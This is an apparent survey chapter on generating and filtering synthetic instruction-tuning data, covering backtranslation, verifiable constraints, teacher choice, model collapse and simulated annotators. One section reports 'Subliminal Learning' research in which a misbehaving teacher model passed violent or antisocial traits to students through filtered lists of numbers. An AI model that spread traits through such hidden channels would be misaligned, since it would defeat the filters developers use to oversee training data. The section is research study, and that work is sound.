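In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write questions that existing web pages answer well. For a page about descaling kettles, the model would write a question about how to descale a kettle. The term "backtranslation" comes from machine translation, where researchers have a model write the source sentence for a given sentence in the target language.

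LLaMA learned to predict an instruction from an answer by training on 3,200 human-written instruction-answer pairs. The model then wrote instructions for 502,000 passages of web text. For a passage that begins "Fill the kettle halfway with equal parts vinegar and water", it might write "How do I remove limescale from my kettle?"

Many of the pairs were poor because the passage wasn't a good answer to any instruction or the instruction didn't fit it. A second model, trained on the 3,200 pairs to answer instructions, rated each new pair on a five-point scale. Li and colleagues trained an improved model on the best pairs, used it to rate all the new pairs again, and kept 41,821 to train the final model.

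This selection was essential. When they trained on the unselected pairs, the student didn't improve however many they added. With the selected pairs, it kept improving. They summarised the trend for each dataset with

$$w = \alpha \log N + C$$

where $w$ is the win rate against text-davinci-003, $N$ is the number of training examples and $C$ is a constant. A higher $\alpha$ means a larger gain from the same proportional increase in data. It was 6.95 for their own data, 5.69 for Evol-Instruct and 1.99 for Alpaca. These figures reflect the quality of the answers as well as the instructions, since a different source wrote the answers in each dataset.

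The largest LLaMA student, with 65 billion parameters, had a win rate of 83.7%, compared with 71.8% for the same model trained on 9,000 human-written examples. Results on older tests were mixed. The 33-billion-parameter student improved from 54.8% to 68.5% on hard school science questions but fell from 82.2% to 74.5% on a test of everyday physical reasoning.

### Real queries at pre-training scale

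An instruction a model infers from a document is answerable, but it may not be one a user would ask. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) modeled the form of its instructions on those written by real users and drew their content from documents. This produced about 1.08 billion instruction-answer pairs, enough to replace ordinary text in pre-training, the first stage of a model's training.

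They collected about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, forums, search engines and existing datasets, then removed harmful queries and queries that overlapped with benchmarks. A small model turned the remaining queries, about 18 million, into templates by replacing specific details with descriptions of what belongs there. It also described the kind of document that could answer each template.

An embedding model matches these descriptions to documents. It computes one vector for each whole document and five for different parts, so that the matches don't all concern the opening paragraphs. A simple random draw would include few long, complicated templates, so the program samples the matches to imitate the range of complexity in real chat logs.

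Another small model fills in the template and finds the answer. At least 80% of the answer must be copied text. To save computation, the model writes only the beginning and end of each excerpt, and a program inserts the rest. Finally, a judge model scores each pair from 1 to 5, and the program keeps those that score 4 or more.

One published example starts from an old mailing-list argument about flossing. The template "what effects does [a medical or psychological condition] have?" becomes "what effects does diabetes have?" The answer lists gum disease, dry mouth and tooth loss, and keeps the document's spelling mistakes. Everything in it comes from the document, but as a general answer it leaves out nearly all of the effects of diabetes.

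For the main experiment, Patel and colleagues trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch. Each method started from the same documents and used the same number of training tokens, about 300 billion in the larger comparison. The researchers replaced each document with as many instruction-answer pairs as fit within its length, about three on average. MixEval, in the table, combines questions from many academic tests.

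| Pre-training data | MixEval score | Win rate of the FineInstructions model against it |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 24.0% | 63.6% |
| Rephrased documents | 22.8% | 65.1% |
| Documents with generated questions and answers | 27.1% | 76.1% |
| Mixture of several synthetic formats | 24.5% | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0% | |

The measures also disagree in the third row. The model trained on generated questions and answers scored best among the alternatives on academic questions but did worst on the open-ended requests used to calculate the win rates.

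Patel and colleagues attribute the gains partly to better absorption of knowledge. The separate MixEval results only partly support this. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, the FineInstructions model scored 20.9% and the model trained on the original documents scored 20.4%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the scores were 45.2% and 28.0%. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model trained on the original documents may simply not have learned to pick an option.

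Developers would normally fine-tune the model trained on documents before anyone used it. Patel and colleagues reply that the other synthetic formats also contain questions and answers, but those questions usually come after the document and often make no sense without it. The experiment shows that the pairs are a good use of a fixed number of training tokens if training ends there, but not how much of the advantage would remain if both models then received the same fine-tuning. With 7 billion parameters, the FineInstructions model still led on MixEval, 42.6% to 33.0%, but its win rate against the standard model fell to 59.0%.

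### Instructions for a specialist subject

General methods produce few questions in a narrow field, and a developer may have neither expert seeds nor suitable documents. *DS2-Instruct* (Xu, Samia and Liu, 2026) starts with only a description of the task. A teacher model lists 50 keywords, then repeatedly adds prerequisite concepts and more advanced ones. It also adds keywords from passages retrieved from papers, court documents, Wikipedia and other sources.

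The teacher then writes instructions for each keyword at the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. For the keyword "compound interest" at the level "evaluate", the instruction might be to decide which of two savings accounts is better for a given customer and explain why. Other prompts combine two keywords. A filter removes questions that the teacher answers inconsistently.

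Training on 6,000 examples for each of seven subjects raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 48.9% to 55.0%. Self-Instruct, with the same teacher and human-written seeds from the subject, reached 51.7%. Llama 3 gained much more, from 14.3% to 42.8%, but its starting score was suspiciously low. Before training, it scored 12.5% on GPQA, a four-option test of graduate-level science, where guessing would give about 25%. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, so some of its gain came from learning the format. Qwen's gain of about six points is therefore a better guide to what the method adds.

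The number of distinct verb-noun pairs in the data was a poor predictor of which subjects benefited. The data for MATH, a test of competition problems, had the fewest pairs (1,630), yet Qwen gained 10.7 points. The GPQA data had 6,684 pairs, but Qwen gained only 0.03 points, perhaps because GPQA requires knowledge that a small model lacks. The count was more useful within mathematics, where DS2-Instruct's data had many more pairs than Self-Instruct's and the student scored 60.1% with it, compared with 53.7% with Self-Instruct's.

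### Conversations with a simulated user

Real users reply to answers, ask for changes and refer back to earlier messages. To create such conversations, a model must also write the user's later messages. Xu, Jiang and colleagues extended Magpie to do this by adding a second marker that opens a user turn after the model's first answer. After writing the note to the neighbour, the model might continue as the user with "Can you make it a little firmer?" and then answer that request as the assistant.

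The 8-billion-parameter model sometimes wrote like an assistant in the user's turn. A system prompt that explained the conversation reduced the problem.

Personas can give simulated users more distinct behaviour. *MatrAIx* (2026) built such users to test chatbots and websites, not to write training data. In a controlled study of 400 trials, they correctly showed or suppressed an assigned behaviour 91.5% of the time. This measures how well they followed the persona, which is easier to achieve than realism. Simulated users also don't act on a response in real life and report what happened, for example that a neighbour was offended by a note the model helped write.

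### What each method needs and misses

| Starting point | Needs | Tends to miss | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to rewrite | Existing instructions and a strong teacher | Subjects absent from the originals | Extra conditions without real difficulty |
| An empty user's turn | An aligned model with open weights | Mathematics and reasoning | Many simple requests for information |
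| A persona | A large, varied collection of personas | People whom the collection represents poorly | The same task in a different setting |
| A human text | Documents and careful selection | Requests that no document answers | An instruction that doesn't fit the text |
| A template from a real query | Queries, documents and several trained models | Code, mathematics and complex tasks | A narrow passage as the answer to a broad question |
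| Keywords in a subject | A precise task description and a knowledgeable teacher | New or obscure parts of the subject | The teacher's own gaps and biases |

The published scores don't give a reliable ranking of these methods. Magpie scores higher than Evol-Instruct, for example, partly because Llama 3's answers are better than ChatGPT's older ones. The choice depends more on what developers already have and which requests are missing from their data. The methods are also easy to combine. Evol-Instruct could make Magpie's simple requests harder, and personas could make DS2-Instruct's questions more varied.

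### How a mix of sources changes

Varied sources don't guarantee a varied dataset. Patel and colleagues list all 20 sources of their queries, and the sources' shares changed greatly after the team matched the templates to web documents.

| Source | Queries collected | Share of generated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (expert question forums) | 10.6 million | 1% or less |
| Reddit questions | 7.5 million | about 27% |
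| GooAQ (search-engine questions) | 3.0 million | about 50% |
| WildChat (chat logs) | 657,000 | about 6% |
| LMSys Chat (chat logs) | 559,000 | about 9% |
| Fifteen smaller sources | about 190,000 | 1% or less each |

StackExchange supplied nearly half of the queries but almost none of the final instructions. This is probably because its questions are long and specific, and few web pages contain both the details and the answer, whereas many pages fit a short search-engine question.

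The instructions are extremely varied when measured by template, since they use 4.3 million templates and no single template accounts for more than 0.09% of them. Their subjects are much less balanced, with 36.6% of the instructions concerning science, 0.58% mathematics and 0.25% code. Only 6.4% set a task such as writing a critique, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up more than half of what InstructGPT's customers wanted. The fitted trend implies that ten times as many documents would yield only about 1.7 times as many templates. But 0.58% of a billion instructions is still about six million on mathematics, which a developer could select and give more weight.

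## Who writes the answers and how errors are removed

The teacher model that generates an instruction usually writes the answer too, and the answer is often wrong. In Self-Instruct, the student model improved when a stronger model rewrote the answers in the training data.

An answer should be correct, and the model being trained should be able to learn from it, but most filters check only for correctness. GPT-3 still learned from its own wrong answers to respond and then stop, and a flawless proof may teach little to a small model that can't follow the steps.

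### Keeping the answers that pass a check

In rejection sampling, the teacher answers the same instruction several times, a check accepts or rejects each answer, and developers train only on the accepted ones. If the teacher is right with probability $p$ and makes $k$ independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A teacher model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time has a 94% chance of producing at least one right answer in eight attempts. It can therefore supply training data for questions it usually gets wrong, as long as the check can pick out the right answers.

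Suppose the check accepts a share $t$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

With the same teacher, a check that accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones gives a dataset that is about 80% right. If the check accepts 30% of wrong answers, the figure falls to 58%. More attempts won't raise these percentages, because wrong answers still get through at the same rate. The method also changes the mix of questions. Questions the teacher never solves drop out, and easy ones contribute the most examples unless developers limit the number of answers per question.

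In mathematics, developers can check the final result against a known answer. If there is no known answer, they can use majority voting, which keeps the teacher's most common result. This works well when the teacher's mistakes are spread across many different wrong answers. It is less reliable when a problem has one right answer and one tempting wrong one. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such a problem, the majority of five attempts is right 68% of the time. That figure falls to 32% if the teacher is right only 40% of the time, and further attempts lower it more.

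Voting doesn't suit letters or advice, because two good answers rarely match. Developers often use a judge model instead, but its biases can enter the data. In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) had teacher models write five answers to each instruction and kept the one that a judge rated highest. They compared training on these selected answers with training on a single unfiltered answer in nine teacher-student pairs. With the selected answers, the students' scores on WildBench, a test built from 1,024 real conversations, were higher by an average of 1.3 points but slightly lower in two pairs. The selected answers cost about ten times as much to produce.

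### Constraints that a program can verify

Some requirements can be checked without a judge. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) listed 25 types of checkable constraint, including word limits, required keywords, a fixed number of bullet points and a ban on commas. They used these to build IFEval, a benchmark of 541 test prompts. They attached one to three random constraints to ordinary requests, had a language model remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, and then checked every prompt by hand.

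A prompt in this format might be "Write a note asking my upstairs neighbour to turn the music down after eleven. Use less than 60 words. Do not use any commas. End with a postscript starting with P.S." Suppose a model writes "Sure, here is a note:" on the first line, then "Hi Sam. I start work at six and can hear your music through the ceiling. Could you turn it down after eleven?" and, on the last line, "P.S. Thank you!"

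| Constraint | Strict result | Loose result |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 words | Pass (30 words) | Pass |
| No commas | Fail (comma after "Sure") | Pass without the first line |
| Postscript | Pass | Pass |

The strict score uses the response as written. The loose score also uses versions with the first line, the last line, the asterisks for bold or italic text, or any combination of these removed. A constraint passes if any of the eight versions meets it. This prevents a harmless introduction from causing a failure, but it can also hide a real mistake. For example, a 62-word response would pass a 60-word limit if its first line were a five-word introduction.

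IFEval measures the share of constraints met and the share of prompts with every constraint met. Under strict scoring, the response here meets two of its three constraints, so the prompt does not count as fully satisfied. In the original test, GPT-4 met 83.6% of the constraints under strict scoring and fully satisfied 76.9% of the prompts.

These programs check only the constraints. The response "Turn it down or I'll call the police. P.S. I mean it." meets all three constraints in the example. One published prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The sample response names John Gamgee, London and 1876, but the program would accept any other name and date. Other requirements, such as a funny tone, have no agreed test that a program could apply.

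### Letting a model write the checks

Someone still has to write a program for each type of constraint. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, gave this job to a language model as well. Their method, AutoIF, has five steps:

1. People write a few seed constraints, such as using only words that begin with B, and a model writes variations.
2. For each constraint, the model writes several checking programs and several test cases, which are sample responses with the verdict a checker should give.
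3. A filter drops programs that don't run. It keeps a program only if it gets more than half of the test cases right, and a test case only if more than half of the programs agree with it.
4. The model describes each program in words. A second model compares this description with the original constraint, and the filter drops any pair that contradict each other.
5. The constraint joins a real user's request, the model writes several responses, and the programs check them. The model also rates how well the request, constraint and response fit together, and the filter drops anything below 8 out of 10.

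The final rating removes impossible combinations, such as a request for a news article limited to two words. Responses that pass become examples for the model to imitate, while those that fail every program become the rejected responses in preference pairs.

Step 3 is majority voting over programs, so it can fail in the same way. Suppose the constraint is "Include a number in every sentence." If most of the programs and test cases count only digits as numbers, they will agree with one another and reject "I have three cats." Step 4 may not catch the error, because "include a digit in every sentence" doesn't contradict the original constraint. For Qwen2-7B, a small open model, the filters together accounted for 2.2 of the 3.0 points that AutoIF added on IFEval.

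The table shows this model's results when either a larger Qwen2 model or GPT-4 wrote the data. FollowBench tests more open-ended constraints, many of which need a strong model as judge.

| Training of Qwen2-7B | IFEval prompts, loose | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.6% | 52.3% |
| Conversations shared by ChatGPT users | 33.5% | 50.5% |
| AutoIF, Qwen2-72B as teacher | 46.6% | 56.6% |
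| AutoIF, GPT-4 as teacher | 59.5% | 55.7% |

Training on GPT-4's data raised the IFEval score five times as much as training on Qwen2-72B's data, but it raised the FollowBench score slightly less. The ability to satisfy checkable constraints carried over to open-ended ones, but the extra 13 points on IFEval brought no further gain on FollowBench. A high IFEval score may also partly reflect overfitting to the benchmark's 25 types of constraint.

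A stricter filter can give worse results. Dong and colleagues got the best results when they kept responses that passed at least 80% of the programs. Requiring responses to pass every program left less data and lowered the score. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) similarly reports that selecting the best examples from a dataset helped on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset gave better results on IFEval.

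Researchers have since extended the approach to more varied and complex constraints and used the checks directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, according to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026). Most of these benchmarks are still in English, and their checks may not work in other languages. For example, a program that counts words by looking for spaces won't work in Chinese.

### Style, skill and knowledge

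A correct answer from a stronger model may still teach the student less than it appears to. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues argued this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), when many developers were training open models on ChatGPT's answers. They found that this training improved a student's style and how well it followed instructions, but improved its factual accuracy, programming and problem solving much less. Crowd workers had trouble telling the student models from ChatGPT, even though other tests showed clear differences.

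A plausible reason is that fine-tuning rewards a student for reproducing the teacher's words, whether or not it has the knowledge behind them. A student that has never learned the capital of Tanzania can still learn to name a city in a confident sentence. Alpaca fits this pattern, since it tied with its teacher in a human comparison but invented facts more often. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company with a better base model has an advantage that competitors can't copy cheaply, while companies with equally good base models can easily copy each other's chatbots.

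In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) compared two large public datasets, Tulu 3 and SmolTalk. They trained the same two base models on each, with the same settings, and ran the same 14 benchmarks. Tulu 3 has 940,000 examples, of which over a third are mathematics and 95% are single exchanges. SmolTalk has about 1.1 million examples, 70% of them longer conversations, and includes more editing and creative writing than Tulu 3. Models wrote much of both datasets. The table shows the scores for Llama-3.1-8B in per cent.

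| Test | Base model | Tulu | SmolTalk | TuluTalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 12.5 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 74.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50.6 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 34.8 | 58.5 | 54.5 | 56.5 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 65.0 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 63.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 45.2 | 46.4 | 55.7 | 53.2 |
| Average of all 14 | 41.7 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 51.6 |

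The MMLU scores support the imitation argument, since nearly a million examples added no academic knowledge and the score fell slightly. But mathematics and programming scores rose by over 20 points with Tulu, which is hard to describe as a change of style. Llama probably had much of this ability already, and training made it easier to use. The other base model, SmolLM2, has 1.7 billion parameters and could barely program. Its HumanEval score rose only from 0.6% to 1.8% with either dataset, or from one problem to three out of 164. Instruction data seem to bring out abilities a base model nearly has but do little to supply missing ones.

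The comparison can't show whose answers are better, because the datasets also contain different questions. Their average scores are close, and neither is better on every benchmark. Djuhera and colleagues selected examples from both to make a mixture called TuluTalk. In a trial with about a tenth of the data, they kept only examples that a judge model gave top ratings. A Llama model trained on these scored lower on IFEval and HumanEval than models trained on unfiltered samples of either source, partly because the filter had removed many of the examples that teach those skills. They then relaxed the thresholds to restore some of the missing types of task. The final mixture has 808,000 examples. Its 0.2-point lead over SmolTalk is too small to mean much, but it reached that score with 27% less data.

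### Matching the teacher to the student

If students copy the form of an answer more easily than its content, the most capable teacher may not produce the best student. Several of the researchers behind Magpie tested this in *Stronger Models are Not Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024) by training five base models on answers from twenty teachers. Larger, stronger teachers often didn't produce better students. Ordinary quality scores predicted the results poorly because they didn't take the student into account. The researchers proposed a score based on the average quality of the teacher's answers, reduced when the student's base model assigns those answers low probability.

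The unfiltered answers in the experiments by Ichinose and colleagues show a similar pattern. Qwen3-30B-A3B was a worse teacher than Qwen3-8B for two of three students on WildBench, although the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it isn't clearly the stronger of the two. In another comparison, the stronger teacher did better. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.6 after training on answers from a version of Olmo 3 that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, and 48.0 after training on answers from the finished version. Because the results are mixed, a developer still has to try a few teachers.

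Ichinose and colleagues then took the imitation argument a step further. If a student can't absorb the teacher's knowledge from its answers, they reasoned, that knowledge is noise in the training data. They tried to suppress it with contrastive decoding, which compares the finished teacher with its own base model at every token. For a candidate token $v$, the score is

$$s(v)=\log P_{\text{finished}}(v)-\log P_{\text{base}}(v)$$

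The method picks the token whose probability has grown by the largest ratio from the base model to the finished model. On its own, this rule would sometimes pick a bizarre token that is still improbable, but less so than before. A token is therefore eligible only if its probability under the finished model is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the most likely token's probability. If $\alpha$ is 0.06, for example, an eligible token must be at least 6% as probable as the most likely one.

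| First word | Finished model | Base model | Ratio | Eligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fill" | 50% | 25% | 2 | Yes |
| "To" | 30% | 5% | 6 | Yes |
| "Kettle" | 1% | 0.01% | 100 | No, below 3% |

Ordinary decoding would most often choose "Fill", but the contrastive method chooses "To". Facts that both versions have learned get similar probabilities from each, so they score near zero, while patterns the teacher learned in later training score higher.

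Training on the contrastive answers instead of ordinary ones raised the student's WildBench score in all nine teacher-student pairs, by 3.6 points on average. The contrastive answers cost about three times as much to produce as ordinary ones, but far less than choosing the best of five. A judge model rated the two kinds of answer similarly, so a filter based on quality ratings would not have identified the contrastive answers as better training data.

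It is less clear that the method works by removing knowledge. Ichinose and colleagues tested only chat ability, with a model as judge, so the students may have learned a stronger form of the style that such judges score highly. They measured the WildBench gains with GPT-4o as the judge. When GPT-5.5 graded answers to a smaller set of questions for seven of the pairs, the gains were between 0 and 2.1 points. On MT-Bench, scores rose in five pairs and fell in four, even though the researchers had used that benchmark to choose $\alpha$.

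### Training repeatedly on generated data

A student model can become the teacher for the next round, but each generation may copy the previous one's mistakes and lose some of its variety, a process known as model collapse. Suppose one request in a thousand concerns beekeeping, and each model learns from a thousand requests written by the model before it. The chance that a sample contains no beekeeping requests is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no examples of the subject to learn from, and the subject may never return. Common subjects survive, so the average quality can look fine for some time.

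In the example, each generation's data replace the old. Luo and colleagues recount that Gerstgrasser and colleagues responded to the collapse argument in 2024 by showing that test error can stay bounded if developers keep the original human data and add the synthetic data to it. The original beekeeping request would then remain in every round. But bounded error doesn't guarantee improvement, and other theoretical work suggests that some harm persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

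Luo and colleagues show why lost variety matters with a simplified model, a linear regression. If real and training data vary along the same $d$ independent directions, the expected extra error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{v_i^{\text{real}}}{v_i^{\text{train}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels, $T$ is the number of examples, and each $v_i$ is the variation in one direction. With two directions and matching data, the sum is 2. If the synthetic data have only a tenth of the real variation in one direction, the sum is 1 + 10 = 11, so the error is 5.5 times as large. Language models aren't linear regressions, but the formula illustrates how a large, accurate dataset can still prepare a model badly for unusual requests.

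Their experiment, from July 2026, ran for five rounds. In each round, the latest model wrote new instructions, GPT-5 mini supplied or corrected the answers, and 500 new examples were added to the human data and the examples from earlier rounds. Training always restarted from the same initial model, so errors could build up in the data but not directly in the weights.

Self-Instruct's small gains on reasoning benchmarks, described earlier, come from this experiment. Scores were lower than with the human data alone in all twenty comparisons (five models on four benchmarks), though they did not collapse. Most of the differences were under a point, and each of these could be due to chance. Still, the 2,500 extra examples apparently made the human data less effective.

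The researchers' own method, KITE, aims new instructions at skills the model lacks. It also makes the wording less predictable by multiplying each token's probability by its rank raised to the power 0.75. For three candidate tokens, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 45%, 38% and 17% after rescaling. The model then answers each question ten times. KITE discards questions whose answers nearly all agree, since they are probably too easy, and questions whose answers vary widely, since they are probably too hard.

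Models trained this way beat those trained on human data alone by 0.7 to 1.0 points on average. One kept improving over nine rounds, though by less each time. Because GPT-5 mini handled the answers throughout, the experiment tests self-generated questions, not a model learning entirely from itself. In a separate test without reasoning questions, Llama-3-8B trained repeatedly on its own text, sampled with high randomness, and became steadily worse at predicting real Wikipedia articles.

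### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filters for correctness and variety examine the content of the training data, but Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a teacher model can pass on a trait through data whose content is unrelated to that trait. They instructed a model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and filtered out anything except numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the lists and asked for its favourite animal. It chose the owl about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

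Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher model to behave badly, had it write lists of numbers, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Some students trained on the remaining numbers still gave violent or antisocial answers to ordinary questions.

The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, and it usually disappeared when they came from different model families. This suggests that the numbers contain no hidden message that any reader could decode.

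A simplified version of the theory explains why. Suppose the teacher is the base model with a small change $\Delta$ to its weights. For a small change, its outputs on any set of inputs shift by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how those outputs respond to each weight. Now train a copy of the base model to match the teacher's outputs on the same inputs. With a squared-error penalty, the first training step changes the copy's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To see whether this step points in the teacher's direction, take its product with $\Delta$:

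$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\geq 0$$

The result is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, even if the inputs are lists of numbers. A model with a different base has a different $J$, so the argument no longer applies. The proof covers only one small step and doesn't establish which traits will appear in the student's behaviour.

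Ichinose and colleagues measured a similar movement with ordinary instruction data. They trained Olmo 3's base model on answers from the finished Olmo 3 and compared the resulting change in its weights with the change from the developers' own training. Cosine similarity is 1 for changes in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.13 with ordinary answers and 0.15 with contrastive ones. The student had moved slightly in the teacher's direction, although here the data did concern the behaviour in question.

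Training a model repeatedly on its own outputs doesn't necessarily strengthen a trait. Roe and colleagues (2026), cited by Luo and colleagues, found that traits mostly settled. Still, a developer who suspects that a teacher has an unwanted trait can't rely on reading its answers and deleting the bad ones. A teacher with a different base model from the student's is safer in this respect, but that isn't an option when a model learns from its own outputs.

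## Simulating human annotators to test training methods

Comparing two ways to train on preference pairs fairly takes thousands of human labels for training and hundreds more to judge each finished model. Researchers can do most of this work cheaply with a simulated annotator, a prompted language model designed to label pairs as people would, including how they disagree. They can then collect human labels only for the methods that look promising.

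Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm in May 2023 to simulate human annotators. They wanted to find out which training methods work rather than to produce a good model, so labels cleaner than human ones can mislead as badly as worse ones.

### Three standards for a simulator

A simulator can resemble people in three respects:

- agreement: it picks the response that people pick in a single comparison;
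- spread: its labels disagree with one another as much as human labels do, and over the same pairs;
- ranking: training methods come out in the same order as they would with human labels and human judges.

Agreement is the easiest to measure, but a simulator can have plenty of it and still lack the right spread or give the wrong ranking. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer the friendly note to the upstairs neighbour and 30 prefer the curt one. Two people picked at random agree with probability

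$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

If 70% of people pick the friendly note, a model that always picks it agrees with a random person 70% of the time. A model that picks it 70% of the time imitates people better but agrees with a random person only 58% of the time, which is also how often two random people agree. A model can therefore agree with people more than they agree with one another by always picking the majority's choice.

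Variation in the simulated labels matters for the ranking of training methods because a reward model learns from individual labels, including the unusual ones. Some methods are less affected by a poor reward model than others, so labels that are too consistent can make the wrong method look better.

### How AlpacaFarm works

Dubois and colleagues divided 42,000 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples into four splits.

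| Split | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10,000 | Trains the starting model, LLaMA 7B |
| Preference | 10,000 | Supplies the instructions for preference pairs |
| Unlabelled | 20,000 | Supplies instructions for reinforcement learning |
| Validation | 2,000 | Development and tuning |

The starting model writes two responses to each instruction in the preference split, and an annotator picks the better one. The first simulated annotator was a single GPT-4 prompt. It agreed well with people but almost always gave the same label when shown the same pair again, so the researchers replaced it with a pool of 13 annotators. Five use GPT-4, four ChatGPT and four text-davinci-003. Their prompts differ in the number of worked examples, the number of pairs per request and the format of the answer. Two of the GPT-4 annotators are instructed to favor a certain length, one long responses and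 the other short ones. Every annotator samples its answer with high randomness.

Most of the pool's variety came from the choice of model, since annotators that used the same model tended to agree. The models tended to pick whichever response came first, so a program shuffles the order. ChatGPT sometimes did not choose either response, so the researchers made words such as "Neither" less probable in its output.

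For training labels, a program also flips 25% of the pool's choices at random to imitate people's inconsistency. The evaluation uses the pool without flips to compute each model's win rate against text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions from five public test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness test and 80 from Vicuna.

To check that these instructions resemble real requests, Dubois and colleagues compared them with 200 instructions from the logs of Alpaca's public demo, which they weren't allowed to publish. Across 11 systems, win rates on the two sets correlated closely ($r^2$ = 0.97). The same pool of simulated annotators judged both sets, so this result supports the choice of instructions but doesn't validate the annotators.

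The human labels came from crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers gave 34 people a 25-question test and kept the 16 whose answers best matched the researchers' own. They later dropped one worker whose labels matched GPT-4's only about half the time. That person may well have been guessing, but removing people who disagree with GPT-4 also raises the measured agreement between people and models.

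Human labels cost about $300 per 1,000. Simulated labels cost $12 per 1,000 from the evaluation pool, which is 25 times less, and $6 per 1,000 for training, which is 50 times less. Labelling the preference split cost $3,000 with human annotators and would cost about $60 with simulated ones. Evaluating one model on the 805 instructions cost $242 with human annotators and would cost just under $10 with the evaluation pool.

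### What the flips change

If the pool prefers response A with probability $p$, then after the flips the probability is

$$0.75p + 0.25(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5p$$

Flipping 25% of the labels at random turns a 90% preference into 70% and a 60% preference into 55%. The order of the responses doesn't change, because any probability above 50% stays above it. However, agreement with the human majority falls from 65% to $0.75 \times 65 + 0.25 \times 35 = 57.5$%. Judged by agreement alone, the flipped pool looks like a much worse annotator, although it has the same underlying preferences.

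The program assigns random labels to half of the pairs. Half of these match the label the language models would have given, so a quarter of all labels are flipped. The models label only the remaining pairs, so training labels cost half as much as evaluation labels.

Flipping some labels makes each label less informative. It moves every preference half as far from 50%, so detecting a preference takes about four times as many labels. With a fixed 10,000 labels, the reward model makes more mistakes.

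They also shrink the rewards, because no preference can now exceed 75%, which corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, in the Bradley-Terry formula. This may partly explain why Dubois and colleagues needed a penalty on drift ten times weaker with simulated labels than with human ones. They attribute the difference to the scale of the rewards and warn that settings that work well in the simulator may not work well with human labels.

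Uniform flipping is also a crude model of human inconsistency. Nearly everyone would prefer a sensible note to a string of random letters, but after the flips a quarter of the labels would mark the letters as the better response. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that real noise is concentrated in complex or ambiguous prompts. Its estimates of the noise in human-labelled datasets range from under 4% to nearly 48%, so no single flip rate would suit them all.

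### How well the simulator matched people

The pool of simulated annotators matched the majority of three human labels 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another human annotator and 68% for the best single GPT-4 prompt. Its preferences for length and lists were also similar to people's. People picked the longer response 62% of the time and the pool 64%. When only one response contained a list, people picked that response 69% of the time and the pool 63%.

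To measure spread, Dubois and colleagues calculated how often one label differs from the majority of three others from the same source.

| Source of labels | Share that differ from the majority |
|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| Pool of 13 | 0.26 |
| People | 0.35 |
| Pool of 13 with flips | 0.43 |

The pool of simulated annotators varies less than human annotators do without the label flips, and more with them, by a similar amount. The single GPT-4 prompt varies far less than people do, yet its majority label differed from the human majority on about a third of pairs. This fits Lambert's rule of thumb that synthetic labels have little noise but more bias. However, some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human labels, because each human majority was based on only four of them.

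For the ranking, the researchers trained models with each method twice, once on simulated labels and once on human labels. Simulated annotators judged the models trained on simulated labels, and human annotators judged those trained on human labels. The table also includes existing models, which the researchers evaluated but did not train.

| System | How it works | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
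|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Existing model | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | Existing model | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | The reinforcement-learning algorithm used for InstructGPT | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | Writes 1,024 responses and returns the one with the highest reward | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | Fine-tunes on the winners of best-of-$n$ | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples | No preference pairs | 39.2% | 40.7% |
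| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples | The starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | Fine-tunes on the preferred response in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| text-davinci-001 | Existing model | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | Base model | 11.3% | 6.5% |

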